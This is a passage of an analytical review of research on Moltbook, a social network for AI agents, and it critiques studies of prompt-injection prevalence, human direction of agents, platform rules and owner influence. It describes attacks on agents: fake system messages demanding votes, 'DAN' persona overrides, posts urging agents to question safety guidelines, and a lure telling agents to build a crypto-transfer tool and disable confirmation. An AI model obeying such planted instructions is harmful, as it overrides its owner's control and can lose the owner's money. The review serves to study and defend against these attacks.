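Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. A person could write a hundred advertisements and have a script publish one every hour, and that account would score close to 0. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts.

### The shutdown as a test

Li's main evidence for the method comes from a shutdown of Moltbook. After the database exposure, the site went offline and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that the shutdown lasted 44 hours and ended at about 13:25 UTC on 3 February. Among authors who posted in the next six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li's explanation is that people actively directing their agents came back first, while owners who had left their agents running took longer to notice.

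The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% that Li reports elsewhere for accounts with irregular timing. Using the higher figure reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33.

The shutdown could also have produced some of the irregularity. An agent that made 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap in the middle, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.5. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Any account that posted before and after the shutdown would have a similar gap, so some of the early returners may look human-directed only because of that gap.

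Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports nearly the opposite pattern. From 3 to 6 February, 47.9% of active authors had regular timing, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li says this happened because heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual work and resumed before people did. The two results cover different periods, so both could be correct. But the explanations conflict, because an agent whose key Moltbook had reset couldn't resume by itself. The shutdown is a weak test of the method if an early return by either group counts as support.

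The dates are also doubtful. Li puts the start of the shutdown at 17:35 UTC on 31 January, 68 hours before the restart, but 10a Labs recorded bursts of spam until 20:53 that evening, and Wiz edited its test post after midnight. A start at the same time on 1 February would give the right length, 44 hours, but the site would then have been down on 2 February. Lewis quotes a Moltbook post from that day, and Li's data include comments from it.

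Li also compared the timing score with two other possible signs of human direction, the content of the posts and the kind of X account behind them, and found almost no association with either. Li takes this to mean that the three measure different aspects of human influence, but it could equally mean that some of them don't measure it at all. The study can't show which reading is right, because Li had no set of accounts whose real operators were known. Li finished the work in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

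The method can probably pick out some automated accounts. It doesn't establish that people were directing more than half of the active ones.

### Viral posts, four busy accounts and long threads

Li used the same scores to trace six topics that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a joke religion called Crustafarianism. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that people probably staged much of what reached the headlines. That may well be true, but the timing adds little support. Li could classify only four of the six originators, and if 15.3% of classifiable accounts count as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time.

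The evidence of coordination among commenters is stronger. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li had collected for the initial period. Nearly all the comments with usable timestamps dated from 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four accounts to one person with a script, but concedes that the unusual variety of their comments could mean there were several operators.

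The 32.4% is a share of the collected comments only. Li puts the total for the fourteen days at 3.86 million comments, and these 131,399 would be 3.4% of that. Even so, a few scripts could produce thousands of replies to other accounts' posts, and a researcher who counted each reply as a separate agent's reaction would be badly misled.

Li also claims that human influence fades as agents reply to one another. In threads started by accounts with irregular timing, the average length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those. Li fitted exponential decay curves and got half-lives of 0.58 reply levels for these threads and 0.72 for threads started by autonomous accounts. But the averages in the autonomous threads were 67, 68 and 38 words, and an exponential decay curve can't fit the initial rise. Only 267 threads were deep enough for this analysis.

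The decline here is mainly in word count, which is a poor measure of influence. If a post told agents to follow an account and one replied "Done", Li's measure would show a steep decline even though the agent had fully complied.

### Claims to speak for someone else

An agent reading the feed can't tell a peer's own words from those of its owner, a stranger or a thief. In Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, made the same point about human readers. An agent that seems to be obeying another agent may therefore be following instructions a person posted.

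In a spam campaign on 31 January, two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 1,884 posts that imitated hidden system messages and contained fake commands to upvote and follow. 10a Labs thinks that one operator probably controlled both accounts. If so, an agent that obeyed any of these posts would have been obeying that operator, whichever account name was on the post. Knowing this wouldn't help the agent's owner, but it matters a great deal to anyone studying whether agents influence each other. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study of Moltbook, limits its findings to text that looks agent-like because nobody had checked that all the accounts were non-human. Some accounts belonged to researchers, including several that Zenity Labs ran for its own tests.

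The fake system messages are also the closest documented case of posts claiming authority from the platform or its software. 10a Labs didn't measure whether any agent complied. An impostor could also copy a real official account, such as ClawdClawderberg, Schlicht's agent, which wrote the site's welcome post.

In the best-documented false claim, an account called SHAKEAI announced on 4 February that eudaemon_0 had adopted its "Constitutional Core". Eudaemon_0, which was already monitoring the feed for a regular news post, denied the claim six minutes later and told readers to check the author field. This advice was useful because SHAKEAI had posted under its own name, but it would have been useless if SHAKEAI's operator had held eudaemon_0's key. Lewis reports the denial but not whether other agents had believed the announcement.

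Few documented posts claim the authority of an owner, Moltbook or Schlicht. This is weak evidence that such posts are rare, because Li, Lewis and 10a Labs didn't search for them as a separate category. 10a Labs included false authority in its definition of manipulative posts, but grouped it with urgency and other kinds of pressure.

Agents on Moltbook discussed how to verify where something came from. An agent called AI-Noon introduced the *isnād*, the chain of named narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet, and eudaemon_0 applied the idea to software that agents share. Lewis found 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts that used the term, and 69% of them named neither agent. The rest mentioned eudaemon_0 about 42 times as often as AI-Noon.

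When someone claims to speak for an agent's owner, the agent can still ask the owner in their private chat. This works only if the chat program identifies the owner reliably, and one tester was able to impersonate an owner on Discord.

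## Counts of posts that give instructions, and of the replies they drew

Moltbook's posts and comments are public, so researchers can count how many tell agents what to do and see how other accounts reply. At least seven groups did this for the site's first weeks, and they reported shares ranging from 2.6% to 27.6%. Much of the gap comes from what each group counted, which may include requests for upvotes, cryptocurrency advertisements, insults, predictions of doom and attempts to steal passwords.

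The replies may show whether agents on the site police each other. Some researchers found comments warning readers about dangerous posts, but others found so much automatic commenting that a few warnings may have made no difference.

### Seven counts

Four of the groups searched for words or patterns. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for any language that might prompt a reader to act and found it in 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%). Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report*, looked only for embedded instructions meant to manipulate the agents reading a post and found them in 506 of 19,802 posts from the site's first three days (2.6%).

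In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang and colleagues who studied OpenClaw's heartbeat) searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days for patterns matching seven kinds of attack, and flagged 15,915 attacks. They put this at about 4% of all content, although it is 3.3% of the posts and comments combined. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) searched 137,014 posts and comments for keywords in seven categories of prompt injection, and reported 13,799 injections (10.07%).

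The other three groups used machine-learning models. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to label 44,376 posts as safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative or malicious. "Toxic" covers insults and hate speech, "manipulative" covers pressure such as scare tactics and demands for obedience, and "malicious" covers scams, theft of private data and instructions for abuse. These last three categories made up 18.58% of posts. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs used a language model and nearly the same definitions on 228,684 posts and reported 18.28%. Zerhoudi and colleagues extended Jiang and colleagues' labels to almost 2.5 million posts and comments, based on how similar each one was to posts already labeled, and got 27.6%.

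| Study | Sample | Dates (2026) | What it counted | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | from 28 January, end not stated | language that might prompt action | word list | 18.4% |
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | 28–31 January | embedded instructions to agents | patterns | 2.6% |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | 28 January–5 February | seven kinds of attack | patterns | 3.3% |
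| Keane | 66,419 posts, 70,595 comments | February, end not stated | prompt injection, including advertising | keywords | 10.07% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts | 27–31 January | toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | language model | 18.58% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | 28 January–13 February | toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | language model | 18.28% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts, 2,100,589 comments | 27 January–9 March | toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments | similarity to labelled posts | 27.6% |

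These samples overlap. Riegler and Gautam run the Moltbook Observatory Archive, which also supplied the data for Manik and Wang and for Zhang, Mei and colleagues. None of the samples extends past 9 March, except possibly Keane's, whose dates are vague. They cover a period when the site was new and full of spammers and experimenters, so they may not represent what agents have read there since.

### Whether a word list finds instructions

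Manik and Wang's Action-Inducing Risk Score is the number of cue words in a post divided by its total number of words. The cues include verbs such as "do", "use", "run" and "execute", expressions of obligation such as "should", "must" and "need to", and markers such as "steps" and "how to". A post counts as action-inducing if its score is above zero, which takes only one cue, so dividing by length doesn't affect the 18.4% of posts classed as action-inducing.

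Most of these words are also common in sentences that give no instructions. The count would include "I use a calendar", "Do you remember your first session?" and "What should I write about?" It would also include "Never run code from strangers", which is an instruction but a protective one. It would miss "Upvote this and follow me" unless the list also has "upvote" or "follow", which are not among the paper's examples.

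Longer posts are also more likely to count as action-inducing. If cues make up a fraction *q* of all words and appear at random, a post of *n* words contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.5%, a 20-word post has about a 10% chance of counting as action-inducing and a 200-word post has about a 63% chance, even if neither gives an instruction.

The 18.4% figure is lower than one might expect, given how common these cues are. The list Manik and Wang used may have been narrower than the one they describe, or many posts may have been very short. The paper's results section also mentions command-like expressions and external links as signs of a high score, but the method section doesn't include links in the score. Manik and Wang report no comparison with human labels, so readers can't tell how many of the 7,173 posts gave an instruction. They do say that the score measures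 wording, not intent. The figure is best read as the share of posts that contain certain words.

Narrower search patterns are better at picking out injection attempts. Riegler and Gautam's main example is the fake system messages from thehackerman, which account for 60 of the 506 posts and are nearly all identical. They include requests in the format that Moltbook's interface accepts, and are hard to read as anything but injection attempts. But narrower patterns can also flag posts that aren't injection attempts. A search for the request format alone would flag a bug report that Jiang and colleagues give as a typical technical post, because the report quotes the format to explain what is broken.

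Keane's keyword search may also have counted posts that weren't injections. In the first sample, 65.2% of the injections fell under "persona override", in which a post tells the reader to take on a different identity. The keyword "DAN", a well-known persona used to get chatbots to ignore their rules, appeared 1,877 times. "Dan" is also a common first name and the Indonesian word for "and", and Keane doesn't explain how the search excluded these uses. Another 16.7% of the injections were advertising, which most people wouldn't call injection unless it contained a disguised command.

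Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. Keane gives the injection rate in the first sample as 18.85%, but 4,209 injections in 47,735 items is 8.8%. Keane presents the fall from 18.85% to 10.07% in the larger sample as a main finding, and attributes it to a single busy account, moltshellbroker. With the correct rate, there was no fall. The account's share of injections supposedly dropped from 27% to 3.1%, but 3.1% would be about 430 posts and comments in the larger sample, fewer than the 1,137 already found in the smaller one.

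Keane also applied the keywords to two other agent networks and found much lower rates, 0.5% on Clawk and 2.51% on 4claw. The paper attributes the difference to the platforms' design. That is possible, but spammers also tend to go where the audience is, and Moltbook had by far the largest audience.

### Why similar totals can hide different posts

The two studies that used language models found similar totals, 18.58% and 18.28%, but this seems to be a coincidence. Jiang and colleagues rated 10.44% of posts toxic and 6.71% manipulative, while *When Agents Talk* reports 3.7% toxic and 12.88% manipulative.

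Spam explains part of this. On 31 January the account Hackerclaw published thousands of nearly identical posts with the slogan "No more humans", including 4,999 in one minute at 16:06 UTC, by 10a Labs' count. Jiang and colleagues found that the share of harmful posts peaked in that hour, at 66.71%. Their largest group of near-duplicates contains 4,535 of Hackerclaw's posts, about a tenth of their sample. If GPT-5.2 rated all of these harmful, leaving them out would halve the harmful share, from 18.6% to 9.3%. The sample in *When Agents Talk* is five times as large, so Hackerclaw's posts would make up a much smaller share of it.

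Toxic and manipulative posts are also hard to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues' two human annotators at first agreed only moderately on the five-level scale (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After they rewrote the guidelines, kappa rose to 0.71–0.75. GPT-5.2 then matched the human labels on 91.86% of 381 posts. 10a Labs reviewed about 400 posts and found that its classifier did worst on manipulation. It warns that this category may be too broad.

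The estimates of the malicious share are more convincing. They were 1.43% and 1.48% in the two studies, or about one post in 70, and a security specialist at 10a Labs checked the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. An agent that fetched 40 random posts per visit, the maximum in Moltbook's heartbeat file, would see a malicious post on roughly every second visit. Real feeds aren't random samples, so this is only a rough estimate of exposure.

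Even malicious posts don't all give instructions. 10a Labs grouped them into 74 classes. The largest was a trading-signal scam with 6.13% of the malicious posts, and the next was false predictions that civilization would collapse, with 5.36%. Just two accounts were behind each. For an agent's owner, the more worrying types are:

- fake system notices that demand votes or follows;
- files that change an agent's settings or add a skill;
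- requests for passwords and secret keys;
- offers of free or cheap access to a model through a stranger's server, which could then see everything the agent sends;
- commands to run on the owner's computer.

10a Labs found such posts in ordinary discussions about tools, trading and automation, where an agent might have good reason to look for advice, so an owner couldn't avoid the posts by keeping the agent out of a few bad communities.

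Zerhoudi and colleagues report a malicious share of 7.2%, about five times as high. Their sample covers more weeks and consists mostly of comments, so some of the increase may be real, but their method probably adds to it. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gave it the label of the closest group of labelled posts. This works well for topics, but it is likely to place a scam close to a warning about the same scam. Jiang and colleagues had rated 6.34% of posts about economics malicious, while Zerhoudi and colleagues rated 48.46% of economic posts and comments malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues also say that two human experts assigned the original 44,376 labels, but Jiang and colleagues had humans label 381 posts and GPT-5.2 label the rest.

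Despite this, their finding that only 19.9% of malicious comments appeared under malicious posts is useful, because it means an agent that avoids suspicious posts could still come across a hostile instruction in the replies to a harmless one. Riegler and Gautam found 28 comments containing ready-made commands in their small sample, 17 of them from one account named after Adolf Hitler. The account told readers that any hesitation they felt came from their training, then gave them a command that would make them follow it.

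### Whether persuasion outperforms injection

Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 61.5% of the attacks they flagged as "API injection" (commands aimed at a programming interface), 31.9% as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection. They conclude from this that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages measure how often their detector matched each type of post, not how often the attacks worked.

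The categories are also loose. The example given for prompt injection is a post that explained a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it. The post is dangerous, but it offers the code openly and doesn't disguise a command. The main example of social engineering is a post by EnronEnjoyer that used the language of liberation to urge agents to question their safety guidelines.

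The paper's one measure of the attacks' success is the scores and comments that posts received. Attack posts had an average score of 309.3, six times the 51.3 of normal posts, and drew about twice as many comments (8.0 against 3.8). The paper classifies the four highest-scoring posts on the site, which had between 585,886 and 730,718 points, as social engineering. It concludes that the site's ranking system rewards attacks.

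These scores can't be counts of agents that liked a post, because at most 10,037 agents were active on any one day in the same data. No post has more than 7,858 upvotes in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later collection, which covers the same period, so Moltbook presumably removed either the votes or the posts. A voting system that anyone could exploit with a short script would explain the inflated scores. Three of the four posts came from the accounts EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, which Li attributes to a single operator.

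The average may depend on very few posts. Calculating from the paper's other averages gives about 5,600 attack posts with a total of about 1.7 million points. If the two posts with more than 730,000 points each were in that group, the rest averaged about 50 points, the same as normal posts. The sixfold difference is therefore weak evidence that agents preferred attacks. The difference in comments is smaller but harder to dismiss, though scripts can write comments too.

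### Bait, disguised commands and public warnings

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes individual attacks on Moltbook in detail. Many began with bait posts meant to attract agents before any attempt to give them instructions. Posts about machines becoming self-aware worked well as bait. Zenity Labs thinks this may be partly by design, since the persona file that OpenClaw refers to describes an agent as "becoming someone".

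Another post included a prediction that it would get a lot of upvotes, and agents made the prediction come true by upvoting it. In the comments, some agents described the trick and explained why it worked. The same post appears to be on Jiang and colleagues' list of the ten most downvoted posts, with 121 downvotes and a title that includes an apology for tricking everyone.

In the most elaborate case, an account claimed that its owner abused it and that it was publishing the key to the owner's cryptocurrency wallet in revenge. This gave other agents a reason to look at the account's other posts. Those posts contained text disguised as official instructions to create a new tool for transferring cryptocurrency and to turn off the step that asks for confirmation. An agent that followed them and had access to its owner's wallet could have lost the owner's money.

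Some commenters recognized the attack. One analyzed it in detail, another told readers not to process the post, and a third warned that it could spread from agent to agent like a worm. Agents could also use a skill to report threats to a shared feed, which people reviewed. Zenity Labs considers this an early form of threat detection by agents, but it hasn't verified whether the attack succeeded against anyone or who was behind it.

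These cases show that persuasion and injection work together. They also show that at least some replies engaged with the details of an attack, which no stock comment could do. They don't show how often this happened, because Zenity Labs selected them for being interesting.

### Warnings and endorsements in the replies

Manik and Wang tried to measure such warnings across the site. They sorted 5,712 comments by keyword into four groups:

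- endorsement, with phrases such as "good idea" or "this works";
- norm enforcement, with words such as "unsafe", "risky" or "against rules";
- toxicity, meaning insults and hostility;
- everything else.

Most comments fell into the last group. Among the rest, endorsements outnumbered warnings, and toxic replies were rare. Warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts, and endorsements a slightly smaller share. These shares appear only in a plot, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size. The paper calls the difference in warnings significant but reports no test.

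They interpret this as "selective social regulation", meaning that agents challenge risky instructions more than other posts, without supervision. A simpler explanation is that posts about security are likely to contain "run" or "should", and replies to them are likely to contain "unsafe" or "risky" even when they agree. If one agent writes "You should check every skill before you run it" and another answers "Yes, unsigned skills are risky", the exchange could count as an instruction and a warning, though the reply supports the post.

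Length could have a similar effect, because longer posts are more likely to contain a cue word and also give a reader more to object to. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts that drew a response averaged 147 words, compared with 34 for those that drew none. Manik and Wang don't compare posts of similar length or topic, though doing so would have been a fairly easy way to test their explanation.

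The sample of comments is another problem. On 31 January, Riegler and Gautam's archive held 2,812 comments, while Moltbook reported 232,813. The archived comments came from 363 accounts, and the seven that Riegler and Gautam list as the top spammers had written 1,123 of them, or 40%. If those 1,123 comments were still in the version of the archive that Manik and Wang used, they made up about a fifth of the replies that Manik and Wang classified.

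Zhang, Mei and colleagues used a much fuller version of the archive and looked specifically at replies to attacks. They classed 7.5% as defensive, 4.9% as compliant and 17.0% as philosophical, meaning the commenter treated the post as an interesting idea to discuss. About 70% were neutral. This suggests that warnings were somewhat more common than visible obedience, and that both were unusual.

These counts don't show that agents resisted more often than they obeyed, because an agent has to write a comment to warn others but can obey without writing anything. Compliant comments are also unreliable evidence, since an agent can reply "Done" without having done it. The paper is also quick to take the philosophical replies as a sign that thoughtful models can't tell a dangerous post from a stimulating one, but a model may discuss an idea at length without intending to act on it.

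Jiang and colleagues take the downvotes on one post as a sign that the community dislikes unsafe requests. The post, which challenged agents to prove they could run a command by running it, was among the ten most downvoted. But it received only 100 downvotes, on a site where the leading posts had hundreds of thousands of upvotes. Seven of the ten most downvoted posts were also among the ten most upvoted, so visibility probably explains most of the list.

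### Peer regulation or stock replies

If agents regulate each other, their warnings should respond to what a post says and change what happens next. Zerhoudi and colleagues doubt that they do either, and report no evidence of agents enforcing community norms. On the site they studied, half of all first comments appeared within 55 seconds. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment got a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

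Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates of others. One reflective text associated with the account botcrong appeared 10,637 times. Comments like this could easily have inflated their count of philosophical replies, since a script that posts the same text everywhere will also post it under posts that contain attacks.

Some of the other evidence for stock replies is weaker than it looks. A language model can read a post and write a relevant answer well within 55 seconds, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge. They also report a vocabulary overlap of only 3.2% between comments and the posts above them, measured as the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. A short, relevant warning could easily score this low. If a post has 100 different words and a reply has ten, four of which are in the post, the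 overlap is 4 out of 106, or 3.8%.

A model trained to recognize arguments between people found no argumentative connection between 64.55% of comments and what they replied to, and classified only 0.01% as disagreement. That would be about 64 disagreements in the roughly 640,000 pairs of messages at the first two levels of discussion. The other studies found objections far more often, so the model probably missed most of them. Because it was trained on debates, it may not recognize a warning such as "Don't install this" as disagreement.

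Most comments were too repetitive or too detached from the discussion to regulate anyone's behavior, but the detailed warnings that Zenity Labs quotes are real objections to particular attacks. There is no sign that these warnings had an effect. The ten accounts with the most harmful content in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so disapproval did them little harm. Nobody has compared how agents responded to a post before and after someone warned about it.

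How agents read the site also limits what a warning can do. The feed requests in Moltbook's heartbeat file return lists of posts, so an agent may read an instruction before it sees any comments. If it acts immediately, the warning comes too late. A warning would help more if it led Moltbook's operators to remove the post, but these studies didn't track removals.

### What happened after an agent read a post

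Neither the seven counts nor Zenity Labs' cases established whether any agent carried out an instruction. Manik and Wang say so directly, and *When Agents Talk* leaves the question to future research. The number of hostile posts measures only what agents might have encountered, and it would be the same if every agent had ignored them.

Public records could reveal some kinds of compliance. Zhang, Mei and colleagues describe a post with a hidden instruction that asked agents to reply with a code word and their username. Any agent that did so would have shown that it had followed the hidden text, or at least noticed it and decided to play along. Zhang, Mei and colleagues give no count of such replies. A later field test took a similar approach with links.

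Actions outside the site are much harder to trace. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in Moltbook's posts and comments and confirmed transaction histories for 3,529 of them. But a transaction doesn't include the reason for it, so a payment by an agent obeying a post would look the same as one an owner made deliberately.

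## Whether owners, the platform or other agents shape behaviour most

An agent on Moltbook reads its owner's files, Moltbook's files and other agents' posts, and any of these could affect what it does. Several research groups have looked for cases where one of these sources varied while the others stayed roughly the same. No study has varied all three, so ranking them requires comparing results measured in different units.

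### Six changes to Moltbook's files

Moltbook's operators rewrote the site's instruction files several times in its first weeks, and an agent that followed the skill file received the new text on its next visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues treated these rewrites as natural experiments, changes that researchers didn't arrange but can study as though they had. They compared 41 successive copies of the files from the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and found six changes. They then compared the site's activity in the seven days before each change with the seven days after it, except for the last change, where they used only four days after.

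| Date (2026) | Change | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | at most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | no visible effect |
| 5 February | a visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
| 8 February | first-day limits for new agents: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community | average first-day actions: 32.91 → 3.96 |
| 14 February | no cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | crypto posts there per day: 24,055 → 4,167 |
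| 25 February | a puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following | posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629; spam: 8.3% → 15.6% |
| about 1 March | a new checklist for each visit | posts per day: 33,868 → 17,616 |

The change of 5 February explains why some descriptions of Moltbook have agents visiting every four hours and others every 30 minutes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. Moltbook's servers can enforce a hard constraint whatever the model does, for example by refusing a new agent's fourth post. Soft guidance is text that a model may ignore, such as a recommendation to upvote helpful posts. The distinction is useful, but the six changes support the conclusion less clearly than the paper suggests.

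### Limits the site can enforce

The most striking result came from the limits on new agents, whose average first-day actions fell by 88%. Their average number of posts barely changed (3.78 before, 3.57 after), so nearly all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per new agent to about 0.4. The limit still allowed 20 comments, so it could explain this drop alone only if a few very busy accounts had written almost all the earlier comments.

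The newcomers were also different. Their number rose from 24,478 to 68,629, and the week after the change included a wave of token minting, in which automated accounts publish short coded messages to create units of a cryptocurrency. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 148,335 agents, counts 356,389 of these posts on 9 February, 96% of that day's total. An account that joins to mint tokens has little reason to comment. The limit probably restrained some scripts, but these averages are weak evidence of its effect on an ordinary new agent.

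A limit in a file also has no effect unless the servers enforce it. The limit of 100 comments a day dates from 31 January. It would have allowed the four busiest accounts in Li's data at most 5,600 comments in fourteen days, but they wrote more than 130,000, so Moltbook can't have been enforcing it on them. According to Li, their share of activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened. That drop is better evidence for hard limits than most of the six changes.

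The effect of the puzzle introduced on 25 February is harder to judge. Posting and spam both rose sharply, and Zerhoudi and colleagues count the puzzle as a failure. But the share of posts that had passed it fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and most of the rest were pending. Multiplying these shares by the daily totals gives about 7,300 passed posts a day before the change and 8,700 after. If pending posts stayed hidden, the number that agents could read rose by about a fifth, while the number submitted rose by 160%. The paper doesn't report how many of the passed posts were spam. Posts were already passing and failing before 25 February, so some checking must have begun earlier. The looser advice on following also took effect that day.

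### Advice that agents can ignore

Zerhoudi and colleagues call the change of 14 February a content filter, but they document only a sentence in the skill file asking agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the general community. Crypto posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that other posts also fell, by about 79%. The request can therefore explain very little of the drop in crypto posts.

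Voting is the clearest case of agents ignoring advice. Moltbook's files recommended upvoting helpful posts, correcting wrong ones and welcoming newcomers, but the checklist for each visit included none of these steps until March. Over the whole 40-day collection, 97.3% of comments and 53.9% of posts received no upvotes.

The March checklist added a step for upvoting and made replies to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that advice works once it becomes an explicit step, but their figures hardly support this. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, and agents took part in 12.7% of their own threads, down from 13.1%. Four days may have been too short for an effect to appear.

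The same checklist contained the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and the paper attributes the halving of daily posts to that line. This is soft advice, although the paper groups it with the hard limits. If the attribution is right, advice can have a large effect, at least when it is advice to do less. But posting had more than doubled after 25 February, so part of the fall may have been the end of a surge. The researchers also split the data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new text, though they date the change to about 1 March.

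Turnover weakens all six comparisons. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting before the collection ended, so the "before" and "after" figures largely describe different accounts. Some accounts were scripts that may never have read Moltbook's files. Still, activity didn't jump at every piece of news. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, found no visible break in posting or commenting around Meta's purchase of the site on 10 March.

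Moltbook's files may also influence which posts get attention. Li found that posts on subjects suggested in the skill file received 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts. Agents that had read the same suggestions may have been more likely to respond to posts on those subjects, or the subjects may be easy for language models to write about.

### Thirteen agents with different settings

An experiment can avoid the problem of turnover by running its own agents. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One was a control with OpenClaw's default files and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The others differed from it in one of these ways:

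- **Personality:** four agents had a new personality file. One explained things at length, one argued, one was agreeable and one spoke rarely.
- **Model:** four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 or Qwen 3.6 Plus.
- **Operating rules:** four agents had more or less freedom to act on their own judgment, with or without memory between sessions.

| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities used |
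|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Personality | 9–261 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
| Operating rules | 66–93 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |

Personality had the largest effect on length and on how often an agent disagreed. The argumentative agent used about three times as many disagreement phrases as the control. The choice of model also mattered a good deal. Operating rules had little effect on length but may have affected how widely an agent posted. An agent with little freedom and no memory posted in eleven communities, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it never settled into a habit because it had no memory.

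The extremes exaggerate how much more the personality file affects reply length than the model does. The agent that averaged nine words was told to speak rarely, so its short replies mainly show that it followed instructions. Without that agent, the longest average among the personality agents is about three times the shortest. Across the five models, including the control's, the longest average is 2.3 times the shortest.

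There was also only one agent for each setting, so chance differences between agents could account for some of the smaller results. At the start of each session, the control and personality agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", but the agents with different models were not. This reminder may have strengthened the effect of personality, and its absence means that the model agents differed from the control in prompt as well as model.

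All thirteen agents read the same site during the same week and followed the same checklist, which the researchers had written. If reading other agents' posts had a strong general effect on style, the agents should have grown more alike, but they were still very different at the end of the week. Wilson and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the agents followed instructions in a post.

### How closely agents resemble their owners

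*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ordinary owners, most of whom don't design a personality for an experiment, still influence their agents' behaviour. The researchers matched agents with owners through the X account linked to each Moltbook profile. Of the 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February, 10,659 had an owner with at least one usable post on X. The researchers compared up to ten of each owner's recent X posts with the agent's posts across 43 features, covering topics, values, emotion and style.

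On 37 of the 43 features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher, but the relationship was weak. The median correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that owners and agents rank in exactly the same order. The strongest correlation was 0.174, for the use of capital letters, which means an owner's rank accounts for only about 3% of the variation in agents' ranks on that feature. Overall similarity in meaning was 0.288 for real owner-agent pairs and 0.205 for random pairs.

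The real resemblance between agents and their owners is probably greater than measured, because half the agents had written no more than two posts, and ten posts on X are a small sample of a person's writing. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same person's style on two platforms correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.15.

It is less clear how agents come to resemble their owners. Luo and colleagues think agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use, because 33 of the 37 correlations held up among agents with no public bio. But agents write their own bios when they register, so an owner may have written a detailed personality file even if the bio is blank. They also say that the owners' posts all predate their agents, which would rule out the agents having influenced the posts. Their data section contradicts this, because they collected each owner's latest posts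 on 7 February, whatever their date, and some owners may have been posting about what their agents were doing.

Agents would also resemble their owners if the owners wrote the posts by hand. When Luo and colleagues removed 942 accounts with suspicious posting hours, 36 of the 37 correlations remained, and 32 remained when they removed 2,142 accounts with irregular timing. This is some evidence against that explanation, although timing is a poor guide to who is writing. The researchers also could not see which model each agent used. If software developers tend to choose a model that often writes about software, the choice of model would make owner and agent look alike.

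Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that an owner's identity had no measurable effect, which seems to contradict the findings above. They based this on owners' bios on X and agents' bios on Moltbook having only 1.9% of their words in common. But any two short bios share few words, 71.1% of the owners had neither a bio nor a profile picture, and the paper gives no figure for random pairs. The comparison of posts is a better test. Luo and colleagues also found that 34.6% of agents had revealed personal information about their owners that wasn't in the owners' public profiles, so material from the owner's side clearly reaches the feed.

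### Whether votes and contact change what agents post

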